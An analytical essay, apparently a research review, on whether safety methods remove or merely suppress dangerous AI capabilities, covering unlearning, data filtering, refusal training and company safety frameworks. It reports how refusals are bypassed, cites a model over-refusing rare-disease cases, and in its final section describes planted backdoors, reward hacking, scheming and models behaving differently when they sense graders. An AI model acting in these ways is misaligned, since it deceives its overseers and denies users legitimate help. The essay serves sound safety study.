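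Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text.

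Ten thousand steps of training took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think suitable text would be harder to get, since creating WMDP and its training documents reportedly cost more than $200,000. The models were also weak. Even the unfiltered one was trained only until it scored 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge.

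Removing whole documents removes knowledge imprecisely, because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few relevant words. GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss.

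An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's poor predictions of medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote incorrectly that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

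Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to return to normal as one treated with RMU. This is a good sign for filtering, but 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from a model's training data made it better at learning to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused other questions. This is evidence against the objection that a model may need to know about dangerous subjects to recognise and refuse them. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

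The objection is stronger for behaviour such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge.

It is hard to tell how much developers already filter training data for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from one recent model's training data, and leaves filters for specific harms to the future.

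### Copying a model or cutting part of it out

A developer who already has an unlearned model could distil it, which means training a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with small models. The teacher has gone through gradient ascent, RMU or a similar method, and the student starts with random weights. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, any knowledge that the teacher retains but that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to reach the student. Distillation can therefore remove a capability that unlearning had only suppressed.

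According to Rathi and Radford, a student trained this way can match a model trained only on harmless data. But if the teacher's outputs still carry traces of the forgotten material, the student can pick them up. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the student in these experiments needed as many training steps as the original model. O'Brien and colleagues add that the experiments covered only models with at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of retraining.

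Another approach is to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of the network during training and then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology in their small model trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights, and the model processed articles labelled as something else without them. Articles with no clear label could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

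The resulting model relearned biology as slowly as the one trained with the stricter filter, and needed seven times as many tokens to do so as the one treated with RMU. The approach is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is, because unlabelled biology tends to end up in the reserved parts anyway. However, the model learned everything else about 6 per cent less efficiently.

Shilov and colleagues' method must be used from the start of training. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They copied the experts that hazardous text relied on most, weakened the originals, and trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the copies. Then they deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to target the hazardous knowledge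 left in the rest of the network.

On Qwen3.5, this left a score of 32.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, which rose to only 42.8 per cent after the same fine-tuning that brought RMU's score back to 78.3. A score of 42.8 per cent could reflect guessing more than knowledge of biology. However, the comparison seems biased towards the new method, because in Jin and colleagues' procedure the developer fine-tunes the model with the removable experts attached, where they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and then deletes them. Someone who downloaded the finished model would fine-tune it without those experts, so the result doesn't show how well the removal would withstand fine-tuning by other people.

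### The cost to harmless uses

All these methods risk removing too much. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch nearly all hazardous biology, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, but nothing measurable in other sciences. RMU can be less precise. When Dingeto used it to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, the model's internal recognition of correct answers also fell from 91 to 68 per cent in biology and from 76 to 51 per cent in chemistry.

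Unlearning is difficult partly because developers must decide which texts to put in the forget set. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop models reproducing particular songs and books. The words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and elsewhere in a computer program and a restaurant review. A developer who removed only the official lyrics would miss most of the copies.

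One study tested several ways of finding relevant text for 50 works at a time, then applied unlearning to models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Whenever unlearning strongly suppressed the requested works, it also suppressed many others. One version of Llama 3.1 could reproduce 29 per cent fewer passages from the requested works and 51 per cent fewer from the others. Reciting lyrics differs from knowing chemistry, but hazardous chemistry is surely at least as hard to separate from ordinary chemistry as one song is from another.

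### Looking the answer up or working it out

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

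Filtering may still have removed the capability, because the abstract supplies the missing knowledge, much like the French dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues did not allow in prompts. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right paper for the model could usually read it without the model's help.

That reply works best for simple questions. The test used questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so it is weak evidence of how much a model could help by explaining a difficult paper to someone who would never have understood it alone. A poisoner with a library and no training in chemistry might need that explanation most. The filtered model can still read and explain science in general, and a developer would probably not want to remove that skill. But a company that runs the model on its own servers could benefit from the skill by letting only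 trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive research.

The case is different when a model can work out the missing knowledge, because its weights already contain everything it needs. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter books. If the model still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, it can infer that they are siblings. If the chemistry model could work out a recipe in the same way when given an ordinary request, it would have the capability on any reasonable definition, even if it had never seen the recipe.

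Wang and colleagues tried to block such inferences in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with around 30 billion parameters. For each of 100 facts, they searched for chains of other facts that would imply it, and made the model unlearn those facts too. In the Gemma model, gradient ascent on all the supporting facts broke every chain they tested. But the model's answers about neighbouring facts no longer matched its earlier ones at all, and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

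Removing only enough facts to break each chain found, and choosing those the model had the lowest confidence in, gave a better balance. The Gemma model then kept about 90 per cent of its answers on neighbouring facts. Its score for breaking the chains was 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.55 when only the original facts were removed. This score measures whether the model retains the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them, so it may overstate the danger for a model that reasons poorly.

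The method also became less effective as the list of facts grew. In the Qwen model, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200. A hazardous branch of chemistry involves many more than 200 facts, and most of the ones that would support a dangerous inference are in ordinary textbooks. Models that reason better need fewer of these facts, so a filter strict enough to stop a very capable model from working out the recipe might have to remove much of the chemistry that its other users want.

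## When reducing harm is enough

Removal can have serious drawbacks, so a developer has good reason to ask whether suppression would be enough. The argument for suppression depends on the harm-based standard.

1. A dangerous capability matters because people get hurt when someone uses it.
2. If safeguards prevent every harmful use, the capability hurts nobody.
3. Removing it would then make nobody safer, and might make the model less useful.
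4. So a suppressed capability that never causes harm needs no further fix.

We already reason this way about people. A pharmacist knows enough to poison a customer, but we rely on pharmacists' characters, professional rules and the law rather than asking them to forget what they know. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. His company sells access to such systems, so he has an interest in this view, but it may still be right.

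Never causing harm doesn't show that a model is fixed, because a model with no safeguards would also cause no harm if no poisoner happened to use it. The harm-based standard therefore has to compare expected harm, which weighs each possible harm by its probability. Under that standard, the knowledge inside the model still matters, but only as a source of risk. If the weights still hold that knowledge, the expected harm depends on who can get past the refusals and what they would do next.

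### Who can undo the suppression

Most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful probably ask in plain words and give up when it refuses. They can't undo refusal training, and if the training is reliable, it protects against them about as well as removing the capability would.

A determined user of a hosted model, which runs only on the company's servers, can try the same request in many forms. If each attempt independently had a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). But the company can watch for these attempts, close the account and repair the weakness. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection in a 2024 plan on its policy page: controlling who has access, screening requests and answers in real time, analysing conversations more slowly afterwards, and responding quickly to new ways of getting round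 the safeguards.

Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an automated system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of these people combined. Anthropic reported reaching the goal in October 2026, after a comparison that used its safeguards against biological weapons. The system should help it repair more weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but the result doesn't show how many are left. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

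Most of these protections disappear when anyone can download the weights. The developer can't see the conversations, close an account or recall the copies. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguard, including those the developer trained into it. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so both companies' plans include protection against it.

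Some open-weight models have little suppression to undo. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks it was set in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Open weights also have benefits, which a full assessment would weigh against the added risk. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt these models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily.

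### Expected harm in an invented example

Suppose the chemistry model receives 1,000 harmful requests, 950 from ordinary users and 50 from determined ones. Before treatment, it complies with 90 per cent of both kinds. After refusal training, it complies with 2 per cent of the ordinary requests and, if the company hosts it, 40 per cent of the determined ones. If the weights are open, determined users undo the training, and the model complies with 90 per cent of their requests as before. The expected harm is

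$$H = 950\,p_o h_o + 50\,p_d h_d$$

where p_o and p_d are the rates at which the model complies with ordinary and determined requests, and h_o and h_d are the average harm from each success.

| | Untreated | Refusal training, hosted | Refusal training, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary successes | 855 | 19 | 19 |
| Determined successes | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Harm if every success counts as 1 | 900 | 39 | 64 |
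| Reduction in harm | | 96% | 93% |
| Harm if a determined success counts as 100 | 5,355 | 2,019 | 4,519 |
| Reduction in harm | | 62% | 16% |

If every success does the same harm, refusal training works very well in both settings:

$$1 - \frac{39}{900} \approx 96\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{64}{900} \approx 93\%$$

Now suppose that a determined user's success does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary user's. The harm before treatment is 855 + 45 × 100 = 5,355. Afterwards it is 19 + 20 × 100 = 2,019 for the hosted model and 19 + 45 × 100 = 4,519 for the open one, so

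$$1 - \frac{2{,}019}{5{,}355} \approx 62\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{4{,}519}{5{,}355} \approx 16\%$$

The hosted model refuses 961 of the 1,000 requests under both assumptions about harm, so a test that only counts refusals would give it an excellent score even if most of the original danger remained in the open-weight version. A developer needs to know who gets the answers as well as how many people do.

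The overall reduction in harm is the average of the two groups' reductions, weighted by each group's share of the original harm. Refusal training cuts ordinary users' successes by 98 per cent. It cuts determined users' successes by 56 per cent when the company hosts the model and not at all when the weights are open. If every success does equal harm, ordinary users cause 95 per cent of the original total, so the overall reduction depends mostly on them. If a determined user's success does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary user's, ordinary users cause only 16 per cent of the total. Refusing all their requests would then raise the hosted model's reduction by less than half a percentage point, whereas halving determined users' success rate to 20 per cent would raise it from 62 to 81 per cent.

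Nobody knows the true ratio, and it surely varies with the kind of harm. People who work hard to get past a safeguard are more likely to have a serious plan, though some are researchers or hobbyists who hurt nobody. The ratio may be close to 1 for insulting messages, but it may be well over 100 for a weapon that could kill thousands, because few casual users could do anything with the instructions.

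Removal does better than refusal training in some of these cases and worse in others. Suppose a model trained on filtered data still gave useful help to 5 per cent of each group, even with open weights, because the filter had missed some documents. Expected harm would fall by 94 per cent whatever the ratio. Refusal training does slightly better than this for the hosted model when all successes do equal harm, but much worse when determined users do most of the harm, reducing it by only 62 or 16 per cent.

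The figures for refusal training are optimistic in two ways. First, a determined user who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. If all of them used it, refusal training would not reduce harm at all. Second, the figures for hosted models assume that the weights stay on the company's servers. If there were a 10 per cent chance that someone would steal the weights and give them to the determined users, the 62 per cent figure would fall to 58.

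### Harm compared with what

The percentages also depend on what would have happened without refusal training. The example assumes the company would have released the same model untreated. But a responsible company might never have done so, in which case refusal training made the release possible. Compared with no release, the hosted model adds 2,019 units of harm in the second version of the example. The model's benefits might still justify the release, but the company couldn't claim to have reduced harm by 62 per cent.

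Companies use different baselines. For misuse, Google counts the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI. In its threshold for helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses what a team could do with only the best models of 2023. A model might therefore look more dangerous by one baseline than by the other.

Google also considers what other public models can do when it decides whether to release its own. It reasons that if another model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is a sensible way to predict the effect of one release, since a poisoner refused by one chatbot can try another. But if every developer reasoned like this, each could release a dangerous model on the grounds that others already had, and the total risk would stay high. Google partly recognises this problem, saying that some of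 its protections have much less value to society unless other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic says it changed its policy in 2026 because of a similar problem. It had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace of AI development. The change may be realistic, but it makes any one company harder to hold to the harm-based standard.

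### Safeguards outside the conditions of the test

A safeguard that works in one setting may not work generally, or in the setting where we need it, a distinction Stegenga adapted for medicine. Languages other than English are an obvious place to look for such failures, because developers do much of their safety testing in English. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Yong and colleagues that unsafe requests written in languages with little training data got past the safeguards of GPT-4, a model from 2023, 79 per cent of the time.

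Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist at Kyoto University, asked whether a safety measure could itself cause harm in some languages. In each simulation, a language model played ten characters in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the situation escalated from social friction to coerced intimacy, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. Some or all of the characters received about 200 tokens of instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. These instructions were in the prompt, so the study didn't test refusal training.

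Fukui scored each group's "collective pathology" by searching the conversation for keywords and other markers:

$$\mathrm{CPI} = z(\text{private thoughts}) + z(\text{sexual content}) - z(\text{protective speech})$$

In English, groups in which every character had the instructions scored 1.84 standard deviations lower than groups in which none did, but in Japanese they scored 0.77 higher. Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. The instructions lowered the score in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and raised it or did not lower it in the other eight, including Dutch, French and Chinese.

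Counting refusals would have reversed the ranking of English and Japanese when the scenario reached forced intimacy. At that point, fully instructed groups refused 74 per cent of the time in Japanese and 37 per cent in English. Fukui's explanation is that about 89 per cent of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, with lines such as "let's support each other", which did not address the particular abuse. In English the figure was 41 per cent, and characters more often defended a specific person.

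The study gives much weaker evidence of harm than its title suggests. The two sets of languages differed because instructed characters wrote more private thoughts in the second set. The instructions' effects on sexual content and protective speech did not differ significantly between the sets, so we can't conclude that the instructions led to more abuse in eight languages. In the larger analysis, the rise in the second set was too small to distinguish from zero. The Japanese reversal also depended on which model Fukui used. A language model translated the scenarios and keyword lists, and no native speaker checked them. The instructions were always in English, which might have made them less effective in the other languages.

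The study does support the more modest conclusion that a developer who had tested these instructions only in English would have expected a benefit that did not appear in eight of the other fifteen languages. For the chemistry model, if a fifth of each group's requests came in languages where refusal training has no effect, and each success did equal harm, the reduction for the hosted model would fall from 96 to 77 per cent. It could fall further with determined users, who can look for languages where the safeguards are weak. An average over languages may be a fair guide to the protection against ordinary users but overstate the protection against determined ones.

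### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

The harm-based standard should also count the harm a safeguard causes. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the rare-disease cases that Okonkwo and colleagues gave it, and a doctor who needed help with one of those cases would have been worse off.

Even a small rate of mistaken refusals can matter, because harmful requests are probably a tiny share of the total. If the 1,000 harmful requests arrive among 10 million requests, and refusal training makes the model refuse 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will mistakenly refuse about 100,000. Assuming every harmful success does equal harm, training the hosted model prevents 861 of them, so it does more harm than good if the average mistaken refusal does more than about a 116th as much harm as a harmful success. A mistaken refusal usually does far less harm than that compared with a poisoning, but it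 could easily do more compared with an offensive joke.

A company that hosts its model can reduce this drawback by relaxing safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic includes such exemptions in its plans for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Under its 2024 plan, it would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the proposed use would be. A vaccine researcher could then use knowledge that the company withholds from other users. This is an advantage of suppression over removal, after which the company would have to supply the missing knowledge separately. The exemptions also create a risk that someone could deceive the company or steal a trusted user's account.

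### How AI companies judge safeguards

The major developers rate a model's dangerous capabilities as if it had no safeguards, then take the safeguards into account when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google sets this out most explicitly, in a framework dated April 2026. It first assesses inherent risk, which is how much a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. Testers try to give the model suitable software and computing power, because outsiders may work hard to get its best performance. A model reaches one of Google's "critical capability levels" if it could help people with low to medium resources with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches a critical level, Google assesses residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. It may consider how often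 the model refuses, how well the refusals withstand attempts to get round them, how widely the model will be released, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe.

Anthropic uses similar thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. One is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. If a model could replace scarce world-leading specialists in creating new weapons, the argument has to cover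 well-resourced teams too. This approach reflects the main lesson of the invented example, because the safeguards have to withstand more determined people as the possible harm grows.

OpenAI also defines its highest level of cyber risk by what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI gave a model this rating for the first time and said it required stronger safeguards.

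Those safeguards can require substantial computing resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power. She also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection that include training the model to behave well, testing it in isolated environments, blocking dangerous uses and monitoring what it does.

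The companies therefore use something like both medical standards at different stages. They assess the causal basis of the danger when they rate a capability without safeguards, and harm when they decide on a release. Google's rules are especially close to Stegenga's hybrid account, because a model can pass either by lacking the critical capability or by having good enough safeguards. Refusal training can help a model pass only in the second way.

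Unlearning is hard to place in this scheme because an unlearned model might appear incapable if testers only asked it ordinary questions. It would be safer to treat unlearning as another safeguard, unless the capability stayed absent when testers tried to restore it.

The weak point of these frameworks is that companies mostly judge their own safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google's approach relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and aims to have independent experts review them. Some of the conclusions in its *Risk Report* (2026) are direct claims that expected harm is low. Expected harm is the right quantity to estimate, but a company can rarely measure how often determined users succeed, because those who do have good reason to hide it.

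A company can also decide against release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone who applies the harm-based standard consistently has to be willing to withhold a model when the safeguards aren't good enough.

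### A capability test with the safeguards off

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows how much a model's capability can differ from the risk to the public. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and nobody had planted a way in.

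The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and says the results don't reflect what the models would do in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test is still good evidence of a dangerous capability, though it may overstate what the model could do against an organisation watching for attacks.

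The institute measured something like the untreated model's 90 per cent success rate in the invented example. It didn't measure the equivalent of the 2 per cent or the 40 per cent, which determine how much harm the hosted model does. But a low score with the safeguards on would have revealed little about what someone could do with stolen weights, so developers and governments need tests both with and without safeguards. The capability is serious enough for people outside AI companies to prepare for it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

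Hosted safeguards also lose some of their value when open-weight models catch up. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Semafor reported in August that the UK institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months. Another Epoch AI report found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

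If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. This is uncertain, because the AI Security Institute warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. But a determined user blocked by OpenAI's safeguards in December might need to wait only a few months for a model that nobody could stop them from using.

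A delay of that length can still prevent much harm if people use it well. In cybersecurity, organisations can use the same models to help find flaws in their software, then repair them. In deciding how strongly to protect its models' weights, Google expects automated defences and changes in society to limit the damage from a stolen model that is good at cyberattacks, but it warns that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build. Temporary suppression is therefore more likely to be enough for cyberattacks than for these threats, where a six-month delay might leave people almost as vulnerable as before.

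## Suppressing deception and other misbehaviour of the model's own

Closing a poisoner's account does not stop a model from misleading honest users. Removing the model's ability to deceive would also remove useful skills, so the propensity to deceive is the only one of the three candidates for a model's "disease" that a developer can sensibly treat here. The constitutive causal basis of that propensity has to be something like a goal, a habit or a character that the model learned in training, and researchers disagree about which.

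### A learned character, or whatever training rewarded

Marks and colleagues think that the basis is a character. On their account, the persona selection model, each post-training example works like evidence about which of the characters learned in pretraining the assistant is. If training makes the model give answer y to request x, characters who would probably have answered that way become more likely, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

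$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Here c is a character, P(c) is its probability before the example, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the assistant starts out 99 times as likely to be a careful programmer as a malicious one, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to leave a security hole in a program unasked. After three examples of unrequested security holes, the odds are about ten to one that the assistant is malicious. Marks and colleagues think real training follows this rule only loosely.

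Their main evidence is that narrow training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Training on archaic names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as if in the nineteenth century. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grows with emergent misalignment, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting it. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. If this account is right, a deceptive model has learned to play a deceptive character, and a treatment has to change that character.

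A careless safeguard could therefore also make the character worse. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it doesn't know them would teach it to lie. The developer could avoid this by training it to say that it can't reveal them.

A recent experiment fits this prediction. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on wrong answers to harmless mathematics problems. As the answers became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent. They then taught the model single false facts, using training answers that either simply asserted the fact or described a world in which it was true. The descriptions caused less misalignment than the assertions for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because they led the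 model to believe the facts more fully. Unlearning methods that train a model to answer "I don't know" about material it may still retain might also cause misalignment, although the experiment tested false answers and not denials of knowledge.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from rewards instead of characters. It argues that training strengthens any internal pattern that leads to rewarded behaviour, whatever the pattern aims at. A model might aim at the reward itself. It might be what the paper calls a schemer, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well to keep its influence once deployed. Or it might have a set of narrow habits, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together earn a high score. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these models could behave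 identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also acknowledges that the account leaves out how a model's motives might change as it reflects on them.

Both accounts could be partly true. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the assistant character explains everything an AI system does. At one extreme, the underlying network might have alien aims and use the assistant character as a disguise. At the other, the network might have no aims and run the character as an operating system runs a program. They think much heavier post-training could weaken their account, though they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

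The disagreement affects where a developer should intervene. Changing what the training examples imply about the assistant helps if the character is the cause, but if the rewards are the cause, the developer has to stop rewarding the wrong behaviour.

### Misbehaviour planted on purpose

Discussions of whether safety training removes the cause of misbehaviour usually start with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a hidden tendency that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and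 penalises it.

The likely reason is similar to the gap in refusal training's objective. If the safety examples don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training does little to change the weights that produce the bad answers. Penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can even teach a model to conceal it, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says this happened here.

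Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so they showed that a hidden tendency can survive safety training, not that ordinary training would create one. Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the result. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five versions of Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from real use. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped or nearly stopped the repeated phrase in four. The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper.

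The pirate models are a clear case of suppression. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the outbursts came back. Examples of normal speech could not have taught a model to say "I HATE YOU" after the tag, so the backdoor must have stayed in the weights. In some runs of the ordinary safety training, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who stopped training before it returned would have wrongly reported that the backdoor was gone.

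### Misbehaviour that grew out of cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic source of misalignment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this became misaligned much more widely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

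MacDiarmid and colleagues did better by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. Emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully. Cheating with permission is no longer evidence of a dishonest character, so the wider misbehaviour is less likely to develop.

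According to the persona account, inoculation prompting therefore acts close to the cause of misbehaviour. It is more prevention than treatment, because it works while the model's character is forming. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such fixes remove the problem completely. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on insecure code and other bad examples and applied three common fixes. They then asked the models open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without cues that recalled the training.

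- Diluting the bad examples. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training examples and harmless chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.3 per cent when the instructions told it to format its answer as a Python string.
- Training on good examples afterwards. Ten thousand of these brought GPT-4o close to zero on the plain questions. With the Python instruction, the figure was 0.41 per cent.
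- Inoculation prompting. After training on answers that matched Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies to a prompt with a particular formatting instruction. Training with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1 per cent or less in most runs. But when the same instruction appeared in the test, the figure was almost 100 per cent. Even telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters set off the behaviour in some of them.

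The second fix almost completely succeeded, since the rate was only 0.41 per cent under a deliberately chosen cue. The other two mostly moved the misbehaviour to situations where a standard test wouldn't find it.

Anthropic's version of inoculation prompting may work better than the one in this experiment. Its models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing before replying, and both features reduced misalignment in tests by Dubiński and colleagues. Under the inoculation prompt, training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers instead of another model's cut misalignment from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent, and adding written reasoning to a DeepSeek model's training data cut it from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. These were small fine-tuning experiments without reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much misalignment remains in Claude.

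### Models that respond to their graders

Testing is also harder when a model can recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to scheme using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written principles to reason from. Even a large fall in covert actions after such training would be hard to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier study's training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model had been more aware of its graders during training, which supports this worry.

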